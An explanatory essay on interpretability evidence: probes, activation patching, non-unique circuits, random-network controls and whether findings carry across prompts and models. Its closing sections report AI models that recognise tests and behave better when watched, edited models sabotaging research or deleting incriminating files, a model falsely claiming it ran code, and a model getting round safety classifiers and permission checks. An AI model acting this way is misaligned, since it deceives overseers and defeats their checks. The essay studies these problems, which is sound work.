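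Work on real probes supports this caution. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, which found that a probe's accuracy was not correlated with how important the property it detects was to the model's task. They also describe an earlier control by Hewitt and Liang, who gave words random labels and found that probes could learn those too. This control shows how much of a probe's accuracy might come from memorising.

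Editing the invented model can show whether A or C causes its output, which successful predictions alone would not show, however many there were. If a researcher takes a negative review and sets C to 1, the output stays negative, but if she sets A to 1 instead, it becomes positive. She changed nothing else, so A caused the difference.

In a real model, an edit rarely changes every output. Suppose that patching a layer from positive reviews into 200 negative ones raises the average probability of the answer "positive" from 10% to 70%. The researcher can conclude that this edit changes the output on average for reviews like these, but not that she has found the model's only mechanism for sentiment. In the invented model, setting A to 0 on a positive review leaves the output positive because B is still 1, so A is enough to produce the answer but not necessary for it. Joshi and colleagues therefore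 recommend testing in both directions: inserting an activation where it is missing and removing it where it is present.

A patch may also change more than sentiment. If the reviews praise comedies and criticise horror films, the patched layer might carry information about genre as well. To separate sentiment from genre, the researcher needs reviews that praise horror films and criticise comedies.

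Researchers often describe their results in words that suggest a higher level of evidence than they have. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, some papers described successful patching as finding "the" circuit. The proportion depends on how you read verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use without meaning anything causal. So it does not show that half the findings were wrong.

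### Running the same input twice

A researcher can measure how an edit affects a model's response to a single review by running the review through the model twice, with and without the edit, and subtracting one result from the other. Everything else is identical, as long as she compares the probabilities of the possible answers and not words that the model picked at random. A trial cannot measure a drug's effect on one particular patient, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it at the same time. The researcher also doesn't need to assign the edit at random, and nothing carries over from one run to the next, as a drug's effect might carry over into a placebo week.

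Joshi and colleagues argue, more pessimistically, that counterfactual claims about a prompt remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong when a researcher has fully specified the edit, since she can make it and look at the output. Their worry does apply to a question such as "would the output have been negative if the model had missed the praise?", which does not specify which activations to change or what values to give them.

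When researchers test a neuron by replacing its activation, the result can depend heavily on the replacement value. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with values from other inputs gave completely different results for the same neurons. Both tests were interventions on real components, so a claim that a neuron "matters" is incomplete unless it specifies the replacement used.

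Researchers also have to decide what to hold fixed when they ablate a component. Other components sometimes compensate, which is called the hydra effect. The output may then stay the same even though the ablated component had produced it in the normal run, as in the example of the emetic and the stomach pump. If the researchers hold the other components at their normal values, the same ablation may change the output. They can use the first test to learn whether the model still gives the same output for the review when other components can compensate, and the second to learn whether it does when they can't.

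Doctors have more trouble than interpretability researchers measuring what an intervention did, though they have less trouble interpreting it. KJ's doctors knew what his missing enzyme did but could not count his corrected cells. An interpretability researcher can measure exactly how an edit changes one output without knowing what the edited number represents.

### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

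Researchers could find what causes a behaviour by testing more components if interventions always pointed to one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether interventions do this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list the possible explanations. Their main example was a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

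They first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network with the rest removed, and found 85 that gave the right output every time. They then tried to interpret these circuits by listing, for each neuron, the logical operations that fitted its activations, such as "both inputs are 1" or "at least one input is 1". The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 complete interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

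Méloux and colleagues then started with two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They tested each match between an algorithm and neurons by taking the neurons' values from a run on one input, inserting them into a run on another, and comparing the output with the algorithm's prediction. They found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

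As the number of neurons in each layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Keeping only the explanations with the fewest parts still left more than one.

These totals partly reflect how simple the task was. Apart from some added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped after four functions. A tiny network's million explanations are therefore no reason to expect as many for each behaviour of a language model. But the problem also appeared in a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers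 alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

Three circuits reproduce the normal behaviour of the invented sentiment model. Intervening on one activation at a time can distinguish them, so this kind of control could reduce the number of candidate circuits. A and B come from an example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), in which either of two pathways is enough to produce the output. In the table, 1 means a positive output and 0 a negative one.

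| Test | Actual output | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review, no edit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative review, no edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative review, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative review, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Testing more unedited reviews would never rule out any of the three circuits, but the last two tests rule out the two incomplete ones and leave only the correct one. Preferring simple explanations would have made things worse, because the two incomplete circuits are equally simple and both are simpler than the correct one.

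Researchers should therefore change components one at a time, in both directions, and report every circuit that still fits. Adding a test can't increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but it may still leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues had already tested their 159 matches with swapped values, and in a large model nobody knows in advance which edits will separate the pathways.

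### Circuits in language models

By 2026 researchers had found similar problems in models trained on ordinary text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests that circuits are still not unique in Pythia, a family of language models built for research, at sizes of up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. This suggests that some behaviours have far fewer alternative explanations than others, so the problem looks less hopeless than it did in the small networks.

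If two alternative circuits perform the same computation in different ways, a researcher who finds either one has learned something true about how the model works. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares this possibility to degeneracy in biology, where different structures perform the same function. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits found with different but defensible methods of analysis and reports that they were not functionally interchangeable. In that case, the researcher's choice of method affects what she concludes about the model.

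A circuit can also be important without being specific to the behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared ablating a circuit with ablating a random set of components of the same size. When the circuits consisted of large components, ablating the recurring parts did more damage than ablating the random set, so those parts mattered. But circuits for unrelated tasks contained largely the same components. Circuits made of individual neurons differed between tasks, but they also differed between examples of the same task.

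For sentiment, a researcher should therefore run at least two comparisons. She can ablate a random set of components of equal size to check whether any such ablation would cause the same damage. She can also check whether ablating the sentiment circuit harms an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, just as much. If it does, the circuit may be necessary for everything the model does.

She may also be wrong to look for only one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual method returns one circuit for each task, which assumes that the model handles all the examples in the same way. "Sentiment" could be a name like "wax", covering reviews that the model processes in different ways. The paper instead groups examples with similar computations, then looks for a circuit in each group. It treats the groups as hypotheses that need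 further tests.

### Convincing explanations of random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to vary with the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested so many places that some matched by chance. At a 5% significance threshold, a researcher who tests 1,000 places with no real signal should expect about 50 false findings.

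*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability research needs a similar check. Researchers can reset a network's weights to random values, which erases what it learned, and repeat the whole analysis. If the explanation looks just as good, its quality is not evidence that training produced the mechanism it describes.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to sparse autoencoders. They trained some autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and others on the activations of randomised copies of those models. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a set of texts were the words that activated the feature.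 High scores meant that the descriptions could be used to predict accurately when the features were active.

In many settings, the randomised models scored about as well as the trained ones. The scores fell to about chance when Heap and colleagues gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, so the scoring method did not give everything a high score. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider for small models than for large ones.

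A randomised network still responds the same way each time it receives the same word, so an autoencoder can find a real feature that is active on "excellent" and little else. Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in randomised models they remained tied to one or a few. The study shows that a good description of when a feature is active is not enough, and that researchers should also report the scores from a randomised copy and test for something the copy cannot do. It does not show that the features in trained models are illusions.

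Even when a feature has a good description, there may be other ways to divide up the activations. Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds the activations from two features, s for sentiment and t for topic. A second autoencoder could use s + t and s − t and rebuild them equally well, since half the sum of these gives s and half their difference gives t. Requiring that few features be active at once rules out many such mixtures, but several sparse descriptions can still fit about equally well. In 2026 Joshi and colleagues still classed the usual evidence from autoencoders as evidence of association. They wanted better ways to evaluate and constrain the method, and did not recommend abandoning it.

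### Testing a probe against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also ran the control on sentiment. It used 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews to train probes on BERT, an older Google language model, and then on 20 copies of BERT with random weights.

The test asks how often a trained network would beat the random ones if training made no difference to the probe. In that case all 21 networks would be exchangeable, so each would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. With B random networks, the general formula is

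p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. If one of them matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or 9.5%.

The probes on the trained BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from the probes on random networks at any layer. A likely reason is that even random layers preserve a lot of information about which words a review contained, so the probe itself can learn that "awful" usually goes with a negative label. This result makes a probe's accuracy on reviews like these poor evidence that BERT learned to compute sentiment. BERT may still represent sentiment, since the test was coarse, with only 20 random copies, and the trained network's advantage over them grew in the later layers.

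Other findings passed the test. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random networks. Probes for the location of places did better on the last layers of a small Pythia model than on its random copies. These copies kept the trained model's initial list of numbers for each word, because the researchers wanted to know what the later layers added. The choice of what to randomise depends on the question, since resetting everything tests whether training mattered at all, while resetting one layer tests whether that layer mattered.

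Random controls take little enough computation to use on large models. Some require no retraining, and shuffling the labels requires no new network. But if a probe does better on the trained network than on a random one, that only establishes a better association. A probe on C in the invented model would pass this test if training had produced C, even though the output doesn't depend on C.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

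Researchers disagree about how much it matters that several explanations can fit the same evidence. Joshi and colleagues think that evidence should be strong enough to narrow the possibilities to one, or to a group whose members differ only in harmless ways. For example, two descriptions that list the same features in a different order are equivalent for most purposes. They call this narrowing *identifiability*.

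They mainly argue that explanations which agree on the cases tested can disagree on others, as "green" and "grue" do for emeralds first examined after time T. They cite model edits that stopped working when someone rephrased the question, and probes that failed on a different kind of text. They argue that a method that has worked so far may be good enough for exploration, but people who depend on a model for safety need to know when the method will stop working. If researchers know that a sentiment feature is identifiable only when sentiment and topic vary separately, they know what to check before using it on new reviews.

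The pragmatic position is that an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control what a model does. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose practical tasks related to their final goal and judge methods by their results on those tasks. Méloux and colleagues also take this position seriously, noting that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Physicists can calculate an orbit without deciding which formulation is true.

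They also describe a dispute in which the two sides wanted different things from an explanation. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues warned that a patch can activate a normally dormant pathway, so that a successful edit gives a false picture of how the model usually works. Wu and colleagues replied that their method still allowed people to predict and manipulate the model. Both could be right, because an edit that opens a dormant pathway gives real control over the model but doesn't explain the answers it gave before the edit.

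Joshi and colleagues object that success on a practical task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the task but fail at the real goal. This is a good objection to relying on one easy benchmark. It shows that researchers must rule out rivals that would lead to a different decision, which a pragmatist can accept, but it doesn't show that an explanation must be unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this kind of pragmatist position, judging explanations by their usefulness but still insisting on random controls and estimates of uncertainty. It adds that anyone who believes a network implements one true algorithm also needs evidence that singles out that algorithm.

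Joshi and colleagues suggest that different tasks need different degrees of identifiability. For classification, any description that keeps the groups separable is enough. To steer a model, researchers may need only the right group of features, even if they cannot separate the features within it. To edit one piece of knowledge without disturbing others, they need to identify the individual feature. A shop that uses a probe to sort reviews can check the probe on a sample of its own reviews without knowing which direction is the real one. But someone who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting a circuit has to know whether a second circuit could produce it.

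## Carrying a finding about AI internals to other prompts and models

A researcher who knows exactly which circuit produces a behaviour still knows it only for one network and one set of prompts. She may want to extend the finding to other prompts, to a network of the same design trained from different random starting weights (a different *seed*), or to a different model. If only the prompts change, the weights stay the same, but she needs to know whether the network still uses the same parts. A new seed leads to different final weights, though the training text is usually the same. A different model can differ in weights, design and training text.

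### A circuit for finding the right name

One of the best-studied circuits in a language model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". In 2023 Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, to a group of *attention heads*, components that copy information from earlier words to a later one. A head *attends* most to the words it draws on most. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a three-step algorithm: find all the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that is left.

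That algorithm should fail if both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by adding "Mary was happy" to the middle of the prompt. In another set of prompts, "Mary" occurred three times and "John" twice. They measured the log probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one, so a score of 2.12 means the right name was about 8 times as probable.

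| Prompts | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit's score divided by the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" twice, "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "John" twice, "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model and the circuit both worked on the new prompts, but the circuit did much better than the model, so the circuit no longer described what the model was doing.

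This odd result comes from how researchers test a circuit. They replace everything outside it with average values, including any connections that made little difference on the original prompts. In this circuit, only the second "John" had a connection to the heads that detect repeated names, so the test hid the repetition of "Mary" and the circuit always suppressed "John". The whole model detected both repetitions, and its predictions were less certain.

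Nainani and colleagues then searched for a circuit on each new set of prompts. All 26 components of the original circuit reappeared, along with its 110 connections and 10 more for each extra "Mary". The new circuits reproduced a little under 80% of the model's preference for the right name. The researchers also found an early head that mostly attended to whichever name came first, which is not part of the three-step algorithm. The description of what the circuit did therefore failed to carry over to the new prompts, even though its components did. A researcher who checked only whether the old circuit gave right answers would have missed this.

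In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Daking Rai, Mor Geva and Ziyu Yao examined how often a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another version's prompts. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and used three models. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits carried over in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

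In one task, the prompt lists objects and their boxes, followed by a question about what one box contains. A faithfulness of 1 means that a circuit matches the whole model. A circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

The overall proportion of 43 in 136 is a poor guide to other tasks, because 101 of the pairs came from the box task. In another task, where the model continues a repeated sequence, all nine pairs carried over in both directions. Extending a circuit to new prompts therefore requires knowing which changes matter for the task in question.

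Using more varied prompts to find the circuit does not solve the problem. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic prompts with the boxes prompts, they found a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so apparently the two tasks used different mechanisms and the mixed circuit contained parts of both. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that a circuit faithful on a set of prompts is also faithful on any part of that set. This is true only if the circuit has to match the model on every prompt. If faithfulness is an average, a score of 0.9 could come from a circuit that works perfectly on nine kinds of prompt and not at all on the tenth.

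Several circuits can fit the same prompts, so running two circuits on each other's prompts gives stronger evidence of whether a finding carries over than comparing their lists of components. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, includes such a transfer test among its six standard checks.

### The same kind of head in thirty-six networks

When two models have different weights, a researcher first has to decide what makes a component in one the same as a component in the other. Attention heads can't be matched by number, because their numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways, or "axes", in which components of two networks can correspond. He tried two of them on *previous-token heads*, which attend mainly to the token (a word or piece of a word) just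 before the current one.

| Axis | Components correspond if they | Result for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job | Not tested |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training | Very consistent |
| Positional | are at a similar depth in the network | Less consistent |
| Relational | interact with other components in similar ways | Not tested |
| Configurational | occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations | Not tested |

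Trott tested Pythia networks of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine seeds of each. He gave copies of every network from 16 points in training sentences from ten English stories, and calculated how much of each head's attention went to the previous token. In all four sizes, a head specialised in this tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, when the network had processed about 2 billion of its 300 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the networks accounted for 95% of the variation in the share of attention the strongest head gave to the previous token.

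The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest networks, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and their positions varied even more across networks of different sizes.

Trott reports that scores over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between networks of the same size and 0.95 between networks of different sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence of similar timing than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will be strongly correlated. The similar starting points are better evidence. Larger networks also had higher peaks, but Trott used the strongest head in each network, and a network with more heads is more likely to contain a strong one.

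The 36 networks had closely related designs and learned from the same text, so they are good evidence about a Pythia model trained from a new random seed but much weaker evidence about a model with a different design or training text.

Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions, so, as he says, their function remains open. The agreement between networks is itself a correlation. A head could attend to the previous token in every network without any later part of the network using the result, like the unused activation in the invented sentiment model. Observing the same pattern in another hundred seeds would not show whether the predictions depend on these heads, but ablating them in a few networks could.

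*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. It looked for the training examples that promote induction heads, a related kind of head. A measure based only on where the heads attend was worse at finding these examples than one that also covered what the heads copy.

### Why induction heads recur

An *induction head* continues repeated text. Suppose an article mentions "Barry Marshall" and the word "Barry" appears again later. A previous-token head in an earlier layer has already added to "Marshall" the information that it follows "Barry". The induction head uses this information to find "Marshall" and make it more likely as the next word.

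*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presented induction heads as a candidate for *universality*, the idea that different networks develop the same features and circuits. The paper analysed each head's attention pattern and the parts of the head that determine where it attends and what it copies. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) located induction heads in twelve models, generally in the early to middle layers.

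*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also tested what the heads do. It trained small networks from five seeds and ablated all but one of the eight heads in the second layer, keeping a different one each time. Across the 40 heads, those with a stronger induction pattern did better at the task on their own, though they still copied imperfectly.

These observations are stronger evidence because we can explain why induction heads recur across models. Trott points out that keeping track of earlier sequences is an obvious way to predict the next token. Ordinary text repeats names and phrases, so a network that learns to copy them makes better predictions. Almost all language models learn to predict such text, which gives us reason to expect induction heads in a model that nobody has examined. The same explanation implies that the generalisation should fail for a network trained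 on text without repetition, because an induction head would not improve its predictions.

We can know why induction heads are useful without knowing how many a model has, which layer they form in or how much else depends on them. Many researchers have wanted to use induction heads to explain *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. But *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* describes a second kind of head, the function-vector head. It compared the strongest heads of each kind in twelve models. Seven models had no head in both groups, and the other five had an overlap of 5% to 15%. It is therefore safer to claim that a new model has induction heads than to claim that they explain its in-context learning.

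The effects of an intervention may not carry over to other models either. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, one kind of change to the training data moved the heads of the 14-million-weight Pythia in largely the same direction. In the 160-million-weight version, the same kind of change made some induction heads much weaker while others became stronger, apparently compensating. A prediction based only on the smaller model would have been wrong about the larger one.

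### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. Modular addition works like addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers train small networks to do it with a larger number of hours, such as 59. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues described an algorithm that one such network had learned. Later that year, *The Clock and the Pizza* named this algorithm the Clock and showed that other networks used a different one, the Pizza.

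Both algorithms first place the two numbers on a circle. The Clock multiplies their coordinates to find the point whose angle is the sum of their angles. The Pizza averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and then doubles its angle. On a twelve-hour clock, 3 is at 90 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The Pizza's average lies in the direction of 120 degrees, and doubling that gives 240 degrees, which is 8.

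The Pizza runs into trouble with 1 and 7, which are opposite each other. Their average is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. Networks get round this by using several circles with the numbers spaced differently on each. If k sets the spacing on one circle, that circle gives a possible answer c the score

Clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at the right answer, so counting correct sums would never show which algorithm a network uses. The network's confidence on different pairs of numbers can show this, because the extra factor in the Pizza's score shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle.

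The networks used different methods even though they had the same task, and their design seems to have influenced which method they used. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the Pizza appeared in small networks with constant attention, which cannot adjust how much they use each number. *The Clock and the Pizza* notes that the Clock has to multiply its inputs, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which standard network layers compute easily.

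*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly equal intervals, such as every fourth number. Each group narrows down the possible answers, and several groups together leave only one. The paper reports this pattern in both Clock and Pizza networks.

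Whether the networks share an algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is. The claim that they multiply the coordinates is false of the Pizza networks, but the broader claim that they combine several approximate remainders may be true of them all. The broader claim covers more networks but supports fewer predictions about each. It doesn't predict, for example, which sums a network answers with the least confidence, because that depends on whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

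### What would let one network stand for another

To extend a finding from one network to another, a researcher needs a background fact, as chemists did for bismuth. That fact might be that the networks share a training objective, training data, design or size.

A shared training objective is a good reason to expect models to develop components that do the same useful job, as with induction heads, but the modular addition networks show that models may do that job in different ways. There is less evidence about the effect of training data, because Trott's networks all learned from the same text. He cites work by Zhang and colleagues that found similar circuit structures in models trained on different languages, so some circuits stay similar even when the data differs greatly.

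Findings could carry over more easily between larger models if those models converge on similar solutions. Trott notes a hypothesis that predicts such convergence, and he found that timing was more similar between pairs of larger models. But his largest model had only 410 million weights, and the compensation in the 160-million-weight Pythia suggests that greater size can also make models respond differently.

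None of these facts is enough for every claim. A researcher extending "this model has a component that copies repeated text" to a new model needs to know little more than that both were trained on ordinary text with the same objective. To extend "ablating this head removes the behaviour", she would also need evidence that other heads in the new model don't compensate for the ablated one.

A researcher might reasonably ask why she should extrapolate at all, when automated tools can search each new network for circuits. Examining the new network directly also avoids the extrapolator's circle. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe how networks resemble each other. In practice, outsiders cannot inspect the internals of many commercial models. Even the company that owns a model cannot run it on prompts that nobody has written yet, and extending findings to those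 prompts matters most for safety.

### Three thousand clean runs

Suppose a company puts a model in 3,000 situations where it could delete evidence of its own misconduct, and it never does. By the rule of three, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million similar situations. If the situations in real use differ in a way that affects the model's behaviour, the bound does not apply to them.

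One such difference is whether the situation looks like a test. Models working through an artificial scenario often write that someone seems to be testing them. Suppose the model writes this in 80% of the runs and always behaves well when it does. Then only the other 600 runs show how it behaves in situations it takes to be real, and they give a bound of 0.5%. Even this bound assumes that the company can tell the two kinds of run apart, and it can't if the model sometimes recognises a test without writing that it has.

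Fortune (2025) reported in October that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception came partly from recognising tests. Anthropic chose not to publish full results from one set of tests on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's system card (the testing report published with a model), as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, explains that the model often wrote that it was being tested. The set also consisted of many variants of only three scenarios, so Anthropic expected the model to recognise the remaining variants as tests too. Running more variants would have made the result more precise but no more relevant to real use.

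### What Anthropic found by looking inside

Anthropic tried to measure how recognising tests affects Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing the model's activations. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes 14 directions in the activations that seemed related to recognising tests. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations on two contrasting prompts, such as a statement that a scenario is real and a statement that it is fictional. The researchers pushed the activations away from each direction and repeated the tests.

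| Test | Runs in which the model wrote that it was a test | Misaligned actions, no edit | Misaligned actions after the edits | The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances to act unethically for its own benefit (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not given |

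In one case, the edited model deleted incriminating files that the unedited model refused to delete. Pushing the activations away from ten random features produced no misaligned actions on the first test, so disturbance alone probably did not cause the failures. This is the same kind of control as the randomised networks, but it is less convincing for the four directions taken from contrasting prompts, because Anthropic matched the size of the random edits only to the autoencoder features.

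Anthropic also considered the alternative explanations that a direction might combine test recognition with ethical behaviour, or that the edit might have impaired the model's reasoning. In the case of the deleted files, the edited model wrote no reasoning about whether to delete them.

With no failures in 100 runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate for that test, but more runs could not have shown what the good behaviour depended on. The edits suggest that some of it depended on recognising the test. The edited model's failure rates still stayed below Claude Sonnet 4's, which suggests that the newer model's improvement did not come only from recognition.

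The 9% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because it was measured with altered activations in an artificial scenario. The features also explained little of the model's ordinary behaviour. When Anthropic gave the 100 prompts to an earlier version of the model and took ten responses to each, the activity of four of the features only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. Anthropic concluded that even perfect understanding of the model in contrived tests would not be enough, and that it needed more realistic tests.

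Later cards found similar effects. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that inhibiting test recognition in Opus 4.6 modestly increased some misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) found that the model's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this distinction had only modest effects on its behaviour.

By September 2026 Anthropic was also using a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns an activation into a description in ordinary English. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), two versions of one model, reports scores from about 4,100 automated investigations of the model's behaviour. Anthropic used the autoencoder alongside these investigations, and another Claude model compared the descriptions with what the model had written.

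In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and claimed that the new version had won in its test runs. The model had no way to run code, so the conversation alone showed that the claim was false. The descriptions of its activations included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which suggests that the activations carried the correct information while the model wrote the false claim. In other cases, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised a test and failed it anyway. If those descriptions are right, recognising a test does not always make a model behave better.

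These readings are evidence of association, like those from a probe. The card does not report changing the activations to see whether the false claim would disappear. The readings also can't show how common such cases are, because Anthropic mostly examined conversations that its monitoring had already flagged. All the activations came from an early version of the model, so applying the results to the released version is a further extrapolation. Differences between versions can matter, as an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the edits than the final one did.

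*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post from June 2026, raises another problem. Many of the evaluators in Anthropic's tests belong to the same family as the model they evaluate, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The same problem may affect the Claude model that compared the descriptions, although people reviewed the patterns it found.

Monitoring real use avoids part of the problem with tests. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model got around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or started other agents with those checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. This figure counts only what the monitoring caught, and Anthropic's staff may use the model differently than customers do.

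In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent disclosures of how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It said its findings from the activations were consistent with earlier models and were not a sign of significant misalignment.
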